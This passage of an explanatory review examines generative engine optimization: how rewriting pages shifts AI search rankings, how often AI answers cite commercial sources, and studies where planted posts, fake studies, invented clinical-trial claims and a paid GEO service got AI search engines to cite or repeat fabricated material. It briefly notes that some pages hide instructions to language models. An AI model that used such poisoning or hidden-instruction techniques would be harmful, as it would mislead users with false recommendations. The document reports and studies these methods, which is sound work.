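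Puerto and colleagues also argue that the 2023 results agree with theirs, because scores there generally fell when adjusted for position. This isn't convincing, because eight of the nine methods still beat the unmodified pages, even though the position-adjusted scores are mostly slightly lower than the plain word counts. The measures alone therefore don't settle the matter.

The choice of model probably matters too. In both experiments, a single language model stood in for a whole AI search engine, and models differ a lot in how they respond to the same rewrite. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. It had five models rank products before and after sellers' descriptions were rewritten.

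Researchers collected 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable products and matched each with 10 Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, a language model rewrote one listing without seeing the request, since a seller can't know what buyers will ask. The model was first given a one-sentence instruction to make the description more likely to rank high. Averaged over seven rewriting models, this raised a listing by 0.64 places when Llama 4 Maverick ranked the results and had almost no effect when GPT-5 did. A method that works with one ranking model may therefore fail with another, and sellers may not know which model a shopping assistant uses.

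### Guessed rules and learned ones

Bagga and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to test fifteen rewriting styles that sellers might try, such as adding an FAQ, sounding authoritative or writing like an advertisement. Eleven did worse than the one-sentence instruction, which had almost no effect with GPT-4.1.

The researchers then used a language model to refine the instruction for each style. The model read how the rewritten listings had ranked with several engines, revised the instruction, and repeated this on new batches of requests. The table gives the average change in rank, out of ten places, across the five ranking models.

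| Style the instruction started from | Original instruction | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Format it like a language model's output | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| Add an FAQ | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Highlight unique advantages | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Make it persuasive and compelling ("clickable") | −0.62 | +0.06 |
| Sound authoritative | −0.64 | +0.12 |
| Write like an advertisement | −1.82 | +0.20 |
| Tell a short story | −4.36 | −0.25 |

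The clickable style is especially relevant to whether AI answers favor clickworthy pages. It lowered a listing's rank with all five models, and advertising language lowered it even more. This is good evidence against the idea that language models prefer sales talk. However, the ranking prompt also included an instruction to push down manipulative descriptions, so a shopping assistant without that instruction might rank an advertisement higher.

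Optimization made the instructions much more alike, whatever style they started from. The instructions were to write factual, easily scanned text that used relevant keywords and matched what buyers were likely to search for. Three volunteers checked 100 of the rewrites and gave them an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listing. Rewriting can therefore help a little without inventing facts.

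The gains are small. An average rise of 0.2 places is equivalent to a listing moving up one place in about one of every five searches. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, the best optimized instruction raised listings by 0.29 places, about half of what GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved with the one-sentence request. At least in this test, a seller would have done better to use a stronger model than to refine the instruction.

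*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) presents AutoGEO, which learns an engine's preferences as a list of rules and rewrites pages to follow them. Its developers claim that it beats the methods of Aggarwal and colleagues without making the answers less useful to readers. They tested it on the 2023 queries, 2,083 commercial queries from real chatbot conversations, and a set of research-style questions.

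Two of the paper's measures of usefulness require reference answers, which only the research-style questions have. The claim about answer quality therefore has the least support for commercial queries, where publishers have the most reason to optimize.

### A rewrite can cost a page its place in the search

All of these experiments rewrote pages that the model was certain to receive. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), this has become the standard way to compare GEO methods. It is useful because it isolates the effect of the wording. But a publisher also needs the retriever to find the page, and the same rewrite could make that less likely.

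*SAGEO Arena* tested this by running the full pipeline, and concluded that results from earlier benchmarks don't readily carry over to it. According to the consultant's reference page, which cites a survey of the field, the test found that rewriting only the body of a page made it about 16% less likely to reach the top 10 search results and 9% less likely to reach the top 20. But the rewritten pages were cited more often once the search found them.

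Suppose the laboratory's report reaches the top 10 for 50 of every 100 questions about smoke, and the engine cites it for 10 of those 50. If a rewrite cuts the 50 to 42, the engine has to cite the report for 24% of those 42, up from 20%, to keep the total at 10. The rewrite gains nothing unless it raises the language model's rate of citing the report by more than 19%.

Longer text may be part of the reason, because the BM25 stage of *SAGEO Arena* penalizes long pages. Suppose a query word occurs once on a page of average length, and the publisher adds quotations that make the page 30% longer without repeating the word. With the constants given earlier, the word's contribution to the score falls from 1.0 to 0.88 times its weight. A dual encoder could score the longer page differently, so this example doesn't show that quotations would hurt a page in ChatGPT or Gemini.

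Those figures come from *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies published up to July 2026. It found that the most reproducible ways to raise a page's visibility were to be relevant to the topic and to appear near the top of the text given to the model. General writing tips transferred poorly from one setting to another. This agrees with the comparisons of pages within a website, where a good match to the question helped and FAQ blocks did not.

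No controlled test of rewriting on a live engine had appeared by August 2026, according to the reference page. Such a test would involve rewriting some pages, leaving similar ones unchanged, and asking many versions of the same questions over several weeks. Many agencies' success stories rely on little more than a single before-and-after comparison, which provides almost no evidence because ChatGPT often cites different pages when someone repeats a question.

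### When competitors use the same method

A rewrite that works for one publisher may do nothing once everyone uses it. Suppose a language model divides an answer among five equally good pages about purifiers in proportion to their attractiveness, so each has 20%. If one publisher's rewrite makes its page 1.5 times as attractive to the model, its share rises to 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 4) = 27.3%. If all five publishers do the same, each share returns to 20%.

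| Publishers using the method | Share of each rewritten page | Share of each unchanged page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | |

Once all five publishers have paid consultants for a rewrite, each has the same 20% share it started with. None can safely refuse, though, because the last publisher without a rewrite has only 14.3% until it pays for one too.

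Puerto and colleagues found the same pattern when they let between one and ten sellers use a method. Early users gained the most, and the average gain fell toward zero as more sellers joined. This is partly because they measured success by the order in which products were cited, and the products can't all move up. A test like this can't detect whether better descriptions bring more buyers to the whole group.

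Rewriting every page can still shift visibility between them. When Aggarwal and colleagues added source citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked first lost 30.3% of its visibility on average, while the page ranked fifth gained 115.1%. They hope this will help small businesses compete with large ones, but a page ranked fifth may belong to a large company, and doubling a small share may add little. They also did not check whether the pages that gained were more accurate than the ones that lost.

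Bagga and colleagues leave open whether widespread optimization will make product listings more or less informative. That depends on what the publishers add. Each of the five purifier publishers still has 20% of the answer whether they all explain clearly how they tested their machines or all invent their test results. But the reader learns more from the clear explanations, and may buy a machine that doesn't remove smoke because of the invented results.

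## Do AI answers lean on commercial pages?

On shopping questions, at least some AI search engines cite sellers' own websites less often than Google's ordinary results do, and cite reviews and news articles more often. They may not cite fewer commercial pages overall, because publishers can earn commissions on products their reviews recommend. On health questions, Google's AI Overviews cite a few commercial publishers slightly more often than the ordinary results do. It is still unknown whether this makes the answers less accurate.

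### Three ways to lean

People who complain that AI answers lean on commercial pages can mean that the answers cite a higher share of them than conventional search returns, than the question calls for, or than the pages' accuracy warrants. Suppose an answer about air purifiers and smoke cites six pages, three of them from companies that sell purifiers. If sellers own six of Google's top ten results, the AI answer leans on them less than Google does in the first sense (50% against 60%).

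Having sellers' pages make up half of the cited pages may also be about right for someone choosing a purifier, who needs the prices and filter sizes that sellers have. Half would be far too many for "is wildfire smoke bad for the lungs?". To show that half is too many for accuracy, somebody would have to check the pages and find more errors on the sellers' pages than on the pages the engine didn't cite.

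### Who earns money from a citation

"Commercial" covers several kinds of page, and they don't earn money in the same way.

| Type of page | Example | How it earns money | Does it need a click? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-owned | A manufacturer's product page | The manufacturer sells purifiers | No, if the answer names the machine and the reader buys it anywhere |
| Affiliate review | A "10 best purifiers" list with tagged links to a shop | The shop pays a commission when a reader follows a link and buys | Yes |
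| Sponsored article | A news article that the manufacturer paid for | The manufacturer pays the publisher up front and hopes for sales | No |
| Independent coverage | A consumer magazine's test | Subscriptions, display ads or public money | Usually |

The types overlap. A magazine can buy ten purifiers, test them honestly and still put commission links under the results. Although a commission doesn't make a review wrong, it gives the reviewer a reason to recommend something and to prefer products that pay one.

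AI answers may change which of these types is worth producing. An affiliate with a 4% commission on a $250 purifier earns $10 per sale, but only if the reader clicks through. A study by Chapekis and Lieb, which *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarizes, found that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Manufacturers don't depend on that click, so one would expect money to move from affiliate lists toward sponsored articles and brand pages. This is a guess from the incentives, and nobody has measured it here.

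### What ordinary search returns

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline for conventional search. The researchers searched for "best" plus the name of a product category, for 7,392 categories from headphones to anvils, and saved the top 20 results from three search engines. They repeated the searches for about a year, until September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. They counted a page as affiliate marketing if at least one of its links matched a pattern used by any of nine large affiliate networks, and as a review if its headings had phrases such as "top picks".

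| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| BM25 search of a collection of popular web pages | 18% | 39% |
| The whole collection | 2.35% | 7% |

Google's 29% is more fairly compared with BM25's 18% than with the 2.35% at the bottom, because the BM25 search answered the same queries, while most web pages have nothing to do with choosing a product. Part of the remaining gap exists because Google found more reviews. Google returned about 54 affiliate pages for every 100 review pages, against 46 for BM25 and 71 for Bing. These ratios are rough, since some affiliate pages aren't reviews, but they suggest that, relative to the number of reviews, Google returned modestly more affiliate pages than BM25 and Bing returned considerably more.

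These shares don't support the abstract's claim that most search results use affiliate marketing. In the introduction, the claim is limited to high-ranking product reviews.

Pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links on average. Reviews with affiliate links also had the least varied vocabulary, which Bevendorff and colleagues call a strong indicator of lower quality. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because their measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tends to fall as a page gets longer, and the higher-ranked pages were longer. The researchers did not check whether the recommended products were any good.

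The researchers also sorted the most common websites by hand. Of 45 sites in the Google results, 14 were magazines or newspapers, 14 were shops, 7 were "review farms" that turn out low-effort product lists, 5 were social media, 4 were spam, and 1 was an authentic review site with real product tests. The two raters agreed on 76% of sites and mostly disagreed about whether a site was a review farm or something slightly better or worse.

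The results improved during the study. Google's updates repeatedly pushed affiliate spam down, although some of it returned between updates, and Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google's search liaison responded to headlines about Google getting worse by saying the study had found the opposite. He was partly right, but Bevendorff and colleagues also found that vocabulary kept getting more repetitive on all the search engines. Their data is three years old, so the 29% figure may not describe Google's results in 2026.

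### Fewer sellers, more reviewers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization: How to Dominate AI Search*, compared Google with a version of GPT-4o that searches the web. They wrote 1,000 prompts such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10", ran them for the United States and Canada, and analyzed three product types in detail. A language model labeled each cited website as brand (a company that sells the product or service), earned (independent media, review and comparison sites) or social (forums and other user-generated content).

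| | Brand: Google | Brand: GPT-4o | Earned: Google | Earned: GPT-4o | Social: Google | Social: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | 39.5% | 18.1% | 45.1% | 81.9% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Cars, Canada | 36.6% | 30.9% | 40.6% | 69.1% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Electronics, US | 32.9% | about 8% | about 52% | 92.1% | 15.4% | almost 0% |
| Electronics, Canada | 22.8% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 77.6% | 23.1% | 0.3% |
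| Software, US | 43.7% | 26.7% | 45.4% | 72.7% | 10.9% | almost 0% |
| Software, Canada | 53.8% | 25.8% | 31.8% | 74.2% | 14.4% | 0% |

GPT-4o cited a larger share of earned media than Google did in all six comparisons, a preference that Chen, Wang and colleagues describe as overwhelming. By this measure, it relied less on sellers than Google did. But for Canadian electronics, the brand share hardly changed, so the extra reviews mostly replaced forum posts. A phone owner's forum post may be among the least commercial pages about that phone, so it is hard to call this a move toward impartial sources.

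For electronics, about 94% of Claude's citations also went to earned media, but Perplexity gave 53.3% to earned media and 31.6% to brand sites, and the retailer Best Buy was among its most frequent sources. On questions about well-known brands, a quarter of Gemini's citations went to brand sites. Prompts from people ready to buy, such as "Buy iPhone 15 online", raised the brand share in every system the team compared.

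Evidence from China is similar. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that third-party content dominated the citations and that news media alone accounted for 28.8% of them.

Not every AI search engine avoids forums, though. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hagar and Diakopoulos found Google's AI Overviews rely more on user-generated content than its ordinary results do.

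The Toronto team used the companies' APIs, whose results also differ from those of the consumer products in how much they cite commercial sites. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, measured the share of each system's English-language citations that went to commercial health sites.

| Consumer product | Share in the product | Share through the same company's API |
|---|---|---|
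| ChatGPT | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| Google AI Overviews | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| Perplexity | 18.0% | 16.3% |

Anyone who audited only OpenAI's API would have concluded that ChatGPT never cites commercial health sites. The API test used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, the 92.1% for American electronics comes from one API model in 2025 and may be far from the figure for ChatGPT itself.

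There is also no single figure for the share of commercial sources across all AI search engines. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a Maastricht University study, examined 1,536 answers to real product questions. When asked the same question, the ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots shared only 5.4% of their source websites on average, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had no website in common.

### Questions that aren't about shopping

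Commercial pages are harder to justify as sources when the question isn't about what to buy. *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (Li and Sinnamon, 2024) is an early audit of answers to such questions. For seven days in June 2023, Li and Sinnamon entered 48 popular Canadian searches about climate change, vaccination, renewable energy and trust in the media into Perplexity and Bing Chat (now Copilot). They sorted the 355 cited websites into 14 types by hand.

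Business websites received 17.9% of the 3,448 citations, slightly more than government sites (16.5%) and less than news media (21.8%). Their share varied widely by topic. On renewable energy, businesses received 40.0% of Bing Chat's citations and 43.6% of Perplexity's, which included about 30 company websites. On climate change, they received 0.5% and 4.6%.

Li and Sinnamon call this commercial bias and note that they hadn't meant the energy questions to be commercial, but some of them were. "Will renewable energy stocks go up" is a question about investing, and a search for "alternative energy solutions" could easily come from someone who wants solar panels. The audit also didn't compare its results with Google's, so we can't tell whether ordinary search would have returned as many company pages. Its evidence of geographic bias is clearer, since 65% of the citations went to American sources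 although the searches came from Canada.

Li and Sinnamon's business category also left out some plainly commercial sites. They put WebMD and Healthline under "digital media", while Agnoli and colleagues treat both as commercial health publishers. Relabeling sites can therefore change an answer's "commercial share" even when its sources stay the same.

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 realistic health questions to Google and compared the pages cited in AI Overviews with the top five ordinary search results, leaving out videos and pages they couldn't read.

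| Website | Share of AI Overview citations | Share of the top five results |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Britain's National Health Service | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Ubie | 1.4% | 0.9% |

WebMD, Healthline and Ubie together had 5.1% of the AI citations and 3.5% of the ordinary results. This is a small lean toward commercial publishers, based on only three websites. Cleveland Clinic, Mayo Clinic and the National Health Service together lost more than four times as much share as those three gained. Most of the lost share must have gone to sites outside the 12 most common. Those sites received about two thirds of the AI citations, but Agnoli and colleagues don't sort them by type.

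The comparison is also slightly unfair to the AI Overviews, because those with sources cited 8.5 pages on average but were compared with only five ordinary results. Google's results from sixth place down might include more WebMD pages too.

The cited pages scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether a page discloses its funding or names a qualified author. The largest difference was less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

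Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found the opposite for trending searches on all kinds of topics, where the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. The two findings are compatible because Google holds health pages to particularly strict standards, so its ordinary health results are harder to improve on than its results for a celebrity's name may be. The methods also differ, since Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery gave each website a single credibility score and Agnoli and colleagues looked at individual pages. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which sorted websites into broad credibility categories, also found that AI Overviews cited less credible websites than ordinary results did.

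Display ads are another possible sign of commercial interest. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found them on at least 50.6% of the pages cited in AI Overviews. But there is no comparable figure for ordinary search results, and pages with careful newspaper reporting also carry ads.

### Did the commercial sources make the answers worse?

Agnoli and colleagues came closest to testing this. They had GPT-4.1 grade each AI Overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and lost most of the rest by leaving things out. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named specific false or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them.

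These scores were only weakly related to the quality of the sources. Combined scores for accuracy and completeness had a correlation of 0.10 with one set of credibility criteria and −0.05 with the other. Overviews without citations did about as well as those with them (40.4% against 39.2%). This may be because Gemini answers largely from what it learned in training, and the links have little influence. If so, citing a more credible source, such as the Mayo Clinic instead of WebMD, would not improve the advice.

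The researchers didn't report whether overviews that cited more commercial publishers scored lower. They also didn't grade the ordinary results, so the study doesn't show whether reading Google's top five pages would have left a person better or worse informed than reading the overview.

### A third party can have a stake too

The shopping and health findings can both be true, because a third-party page can still have a commercial interest. Suppose Google's ten results for the smoke question are four manufacturers' pages, three affiliate reviews and three forum threads, while an AI answer cites two manufacturers, six affiliate reviews and two independent tests. The brand-owned share falls from 40% to 20%, and Chen, Wang and colleagues would correctly have recorded a strong preference for earned media. But the share of pages that profit if the reader buys a purifier rises from 70% to 80%.

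Nobody knows how realistic this invented case is, but there are reasons to take it seriously. The earned category includes comparison sites, and the labeling did not account for commissions. TechRadar and Tom's Guide were among the sites that Claude and GPT-4o cited most for electronics. Both were also among the most common sites in the product searches of Bevendorff and colleagues, who concluded that adding a low-quality review section to a magazine is lucrative. However, Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's small model was much less likely to cite product comparisons than other pages at the same rank.

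Sellers can also place praise for their products on websites they don't own, as with the hot tub statements on other companies' blogs. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps one GEO network, cites earlier research on promotional content that outsiders injected into reputable Chinese websites. It also describes operations that used many seemingly independent sources to persuade human readers. Generative engines, according to the paper, add a path "that needs no reader at all". An audit that classifies pages by who owns the website would count planted promotion as news or as an independent review.

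The search engine's owner may also have a commercial interest in which sources the engine cites. *User First Intelligence* reports that Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI systems favored content from Google's own properties. Most of these schemes would classify a YouTube video as social, even though Google sells the advertising around it.

The audits therefore answer different questions, and only one of them counted commission links.

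| Audit | Type of site or owner | Commercial interest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Brand, earned or social | Not measured | Not measured |
| Li and Sinnamon | 14 types of website | Only as a "business" category | Not measured |
| Bevendorff and colleagues | Seven types of website | Affiliate links | Not measured |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Credibility score for each website | Display ads | Whether the cited pages supported the answer |
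| Agnoli and colleagues | The 12 most common websites | Whether the page had a disclosure | Answers graded on physicians' criteria |

Bevendorff and colleagues counted commission links on pages from ordinary search results, not on pages cited in AI answers. Their check only compares a page's links with a list of known patterns, so other researchers could run it on the pages that ChatGPT or Gemini cites and on Google's results for the same questions. That would show whether the engines that cite fewer sellers also cite fewer pages with commission links.

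## Does persuasive or planted content win over accurate content?

Persuasive wording can win a language model's recommendation when nothing else separates the products, and invented claims can reach AI answers within days when no other page covers the subject. But when models had information about real differences in quality, they mostly recommended the better product, and planted posts about a familiar question rarely reached the answers. The evidence so far doesn't show that persuasive falsehoods generally beat accurate pages.

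### What would prove the claim

A false page can win for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as matching the question better, belonging to a more famous website, or being the only page in the index. A fair test has to keep these factors the same and change only how persuasive the text is and whether it is true.

Suppose a laboratory compares two purifiers and finds that the Alder clears smoke faster than the Birch. Researchers write four equally long and equally relevant versions of a page about the result. They make a version false by swapping the two names, because inventing a more impressive figure would also make the page more persuasive and mix the effect of falsehood with the effect of persuasiveness. They place each version in turn among the same other sources, including one with the laboratory's raw measurements so that the model can check whether the page is right. Then they count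 how often the answer cites the page and how often it states the page's conclusion. The table shows invented results for the second count.

| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "The Alder cleared smoke faster than the Birch": 60% | "Make no mistake, the Alder leaves the Birch far behind": 70% |
| False | "The Birch cleared smoke faster than the Alder": 20% | "Make no mistake, the Birch leaves the Alder far behind": 45% |

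In this example, persuasive wording adds 17.5 points on average and accuracy adds 32.5. Persuasive wording helps the false page more than the true one, but the plain true page still beats the persuasive false one by 60% to 45%. Proving that persuasive content wins over accurate content would require the persuasive false page to beat the plain true one. Citations alone wouldn't be enough to prove this, because an answer can cite a false page and then reject its claims.

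Most experiments have compared the two columns of this table and left out the difference between the rows.

### What convinced the models of 2023

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models choose between web pages that contradict each other. They had GPT-4 write questions with conflicting answers online, such as "is aspartame linked to cancer". They searched Google for pages on each side and took the most relevant passage from each page. Then they showed a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. The collection for Llama 2, one of the five models, had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

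A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model's answer agreed with it. If a "yes" passage is paired with five "no" passages, each pair is shown in both orders, and the model answers yes in 7 of the 10 contests, the win rate is 70%. Using both orders evens out position bias.

Next, the researchers had a model edit the "yes" passages and measured the win rates again. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective did no better than the control, and sometimes worse. Adding a line at the top identifying the question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. Among the unedited passages, those closer in meaning to the question also won more often, and this link was strong for every model except GPT-4.

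Much of what people use to judge a source therefore had little effect on the models. This hurts an accurate page that cites its research, but a misleading page didn't gain from sounding confident either. The result is more a warning about relevance, which any publisher can add to a page whether or not it is accurate, than about persuasive writing.

The study can't show whether inaccurate pages influenced the models' answers more than accurate ones, because Wan and colleagues chose contentious questions and didn't label either side as correct. They also removed web addresses, dates and headings, so the models couldn't use these to tell a medical journal from a blog.

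When models rated single passages for convincingness from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with the passages' win rates. The ratings were a poor guide to which page a model's answer would follow, so asking a chatbot which source it trusts may not reveal which one it will use.

All five models are now several generations old. Newer systems still seem to favor relevance, since a good match to the question was the page feature that mattered most in the 2026 studies of live citations. But scientific-looking evidence, which had little effect on the five older models, may influence newer ones.

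### Marketing phrases and made-up clinical trials

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested which skincare products GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommend. In the first test, each list contained one real brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications, and the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

They then added marketing language to an invented brand's description, kept the specifications identical, and compared it with the real brand. Without the added language, the invented brand won about 4% of the time.

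| Added language | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof, such as testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Anchoring (a flattering comparison) | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity ("limited stock") | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Loss aversion (what the buyer would miss) | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

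The models mostly ignored sales pressure but treated a made-up "peer-reviewed trial, n=120, p<0.01" as evidence. When the text made its claim most aggressively, the invented brand's success rate fell to 8.8% with Claude Sonnet but rose to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini. Adding testimonials to the trial lowered the rate to 21.2% with Claude Sonnet, so extra evidence can make the text less effective.

Chu and Hou estimate that the authority language had the same effect as adding up to 0.17 stars to the product's rating. If such effects add up, a fake trial could outweigh a rival's real lead of a tenth of a star. They didn't test this, because their persuasion tests kept the ratings equal.

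A separate experiment by Chu and Hou provides some of the best counter-evidence. When the invented brand had better specifications than the real one, the models chose it about 97% of the time. The experiment compares fame with quality, not persuasion with accuracy, but it suggests that models rely on weaker cues mainly when product information doesn't clearly favor one product.

An earlier study, *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025), used products that did differ in price, rating and features. The researchers showed lists of ten fictitious coffee machines or cameras to six model versions. They rewrote one description to include a marketing technique, paraphrased the others so that the rewritten one wouldn't stand out, and asked for suggestions 100 times. The table gives the range of results across models and both product types.

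| Technique | Change in how often the model recommended the product |
|---|---|
| Social proof | +9.8 to +22.4 points |
| Discount | +9.5 to +37.4 points |
| Authority | −20.0 to +20.0 points |
| Scarcity | −13.5 to −22.6 points |
| Exclusivity | −16.3 to −46.0 points |

These figures average only the products with a statistically significant change, in some cases one product out of ten, so the typical effect was smaller, though its direction is still informative. Telling models that a camera was exclusive or nearly sold out made them recommend it less. One sentence in the paper lists both techniques as helpful, but its table and abstract show the opposite.

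The two studies agree on social proof but differ on authority. In the skincare test, nothing else separated the products, so one line about a trial could change which one the models chose. In the coffee machine test, the models had other things to compare. The studies also used different models and wording, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the disagreement. The studies may disagree less on scarcity than they appear to, because an invented skincare brand that won only 4% of the time to begin with could hardly do worse.

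Neither persuasion test had true and false versions of the same claim. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) comes closer, because its tasks had right answers. When models reviewed academic papers, adding prestigious labels such as "Affiliation: Google DeepMind/MIT/Nobel Lab" made every model less accurate, by up to 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. In a shopping test, phrases such as "Flash Sale ends soon" affected some models much more than others. The paper-review result is good evidence that prestigious labels can lead a model to a worse choice. But an author's employer isn't a false statement about the world, and the models were given the candidates instead of searching for them.

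### An invented concept on the live web

On the open web, a search has to return a planted page before a model can read it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested the whole process on ten AI search engines with harmless made-up content. In April 2026, the team at Fudan University in China used ordinary accounts to post articles on nine websites that accept public contributions and that AI search engines often cite.

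Each website received one article on each of three topics: a fictional engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and a fictional keyboard. The articles contained invented names and figures so that the researchers could recognize their material in an answer. They confirmed beforehand that the engines' answers did not contain this material, then asked five questions about each topic every day for a week.

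Eight of the ten engines cited the planted posts about the concept, but only three cited the opinion posts about programmers and three the keyboard posts. Of 1,004 answers, 176 cited a planted post. Of those, 129 were about the concept, 31 about the keyboard and 16 about programmers. If the answers were spread evenly over the three topics, planted posts were cited in roughly 38% of answers about the concept, 9% about the keyboard and 5% about programmers.

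All four engines that the researchers class as English-language cited the concept. The table starts counting on the day each engine first did so.

| Engine | Answers counted | Cited a planted post | Repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |

Grok linked to the invented material and repeated its details, while Perplexity linked to it without repeating any. Counting citations alone would therefore exaggerate how much of the planted material readers saw. The last column would also include answers that repeat a figure in order to question it, so it isn't a count of false assertions.

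Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* notes that the paper doesn't specify which Google product "Google AI" was, and that none of the topics involved a real brand, so the results may not carry over to questions about real companies.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented concepts, including a toy, a snack shop and a theme park, and nine reached at least one engine. The most successful, a photography project, drew citations in 58.1% of answers. An aroma storage box drew none, and the researchers don't explain why.

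Another of their experiments shows how much the website can matter. For each of five little-known travel destinations, the researchers wrote two articles that matched in length and structure but gave conflicting accounts. They put one on a website the engines often cited and the other on a website the engines rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited website appeared first in all five cases. The researchers also put 40 posts on a website of their own, and none was cited within a week. An accurate correction on a laboratory's obscure website could therefore lose to a false post just because the engines rarely cite the laboratory's website.

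AI search engines can keep citing a false page after it is deleted. After eleven days, the team deleted the articles on the original three topics, but several engines still cited some of them during the next four days of checks.

The researchers also paid a GEO company $14 to promote another invented research topic. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had cited one and repeated its invented details. The researchers made only one purchase, so the result doesn't show how often the service works.

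### Hoaxes, parodies and a fake deodorant

Individual cases don't provide success rates, but they cover situations that the Fudan experiments didn't. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it. Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity later described the condition as real, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, which recounts a report in Nature. The papers mentioned Star Trek and The Simpsons, so a careful reader could have spotted the hoax from the text. In a later response to Nature, ChatGPT described the condition as probably made up, but a few days afterwards it again described the condition as real.

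AI search engines can respond differently to the same parody. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made-up disease as medical fact* describes a parody paper about "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars character. Google's AI Overview presented the disease as fact, Perplexity didn't cite the paper, and ChatGPT's search recognized the satire. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, in February 2025 an AI Overview also cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers.

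False claims can spread this way even if nobody plants them. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the SEO writer Lily Ray says she asked Perplexity for industry news. Perplexity's answer described a September 2025 Google ranking update that never happened, and cited two agency blogs whose posts she believes a language model wrote. ChatGPT and Google's AI products later repeated the claim. Ray thinks automated websites copy one another's mistakes until a false claim has many sources. The copies add no evidence, even though they look like independent confirmation.

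In the case most relevant to shoppers, ChatGPT recommended a researcher's made-up deodorant brand over real products, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026). Unlike bixonimania, the brand had many real competitors. We can't tell from one recommendation how often a fake brand would win.

Marketplace discussed such manipulation with Xiyang Hu, a researcher at Arizona State University. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Hu's 2025 paper on attacks against AI search engines models how attackers behave strategically, given the costs of an attack and its chances of success. Those values have to come from elsewhere, and the Fudan experiments provide some of them for a few invented topics.

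Some publishers also hide instructions to the language model in their pages. This is an attack on the software and doesn't test whether persuasive claims beat accurate ones.

### Why an empty subject is easy to fill

A claim is easier to find in search when few other pages cover its topic. The retriever ranks pages against each other, so the best match comes first even if every match is bad. If only nine pages contain the words "Cactus Gravity Protocol", for example, those nine have little competition for the top places.

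Word matching increases the advantage because it gives rare words more weight. In its simplest form, a word's IDF weight is the logarithm of the ratio of pages in the index to pages that contain the word. In an index of a billion pages, an invented name that appears on nine pages has a base-10 weight of about 8.0, while a word on ten million pages has a weight of 2.0. The invented name therefore counts about four times as much as the ordinary word, and almost no other page contains it.

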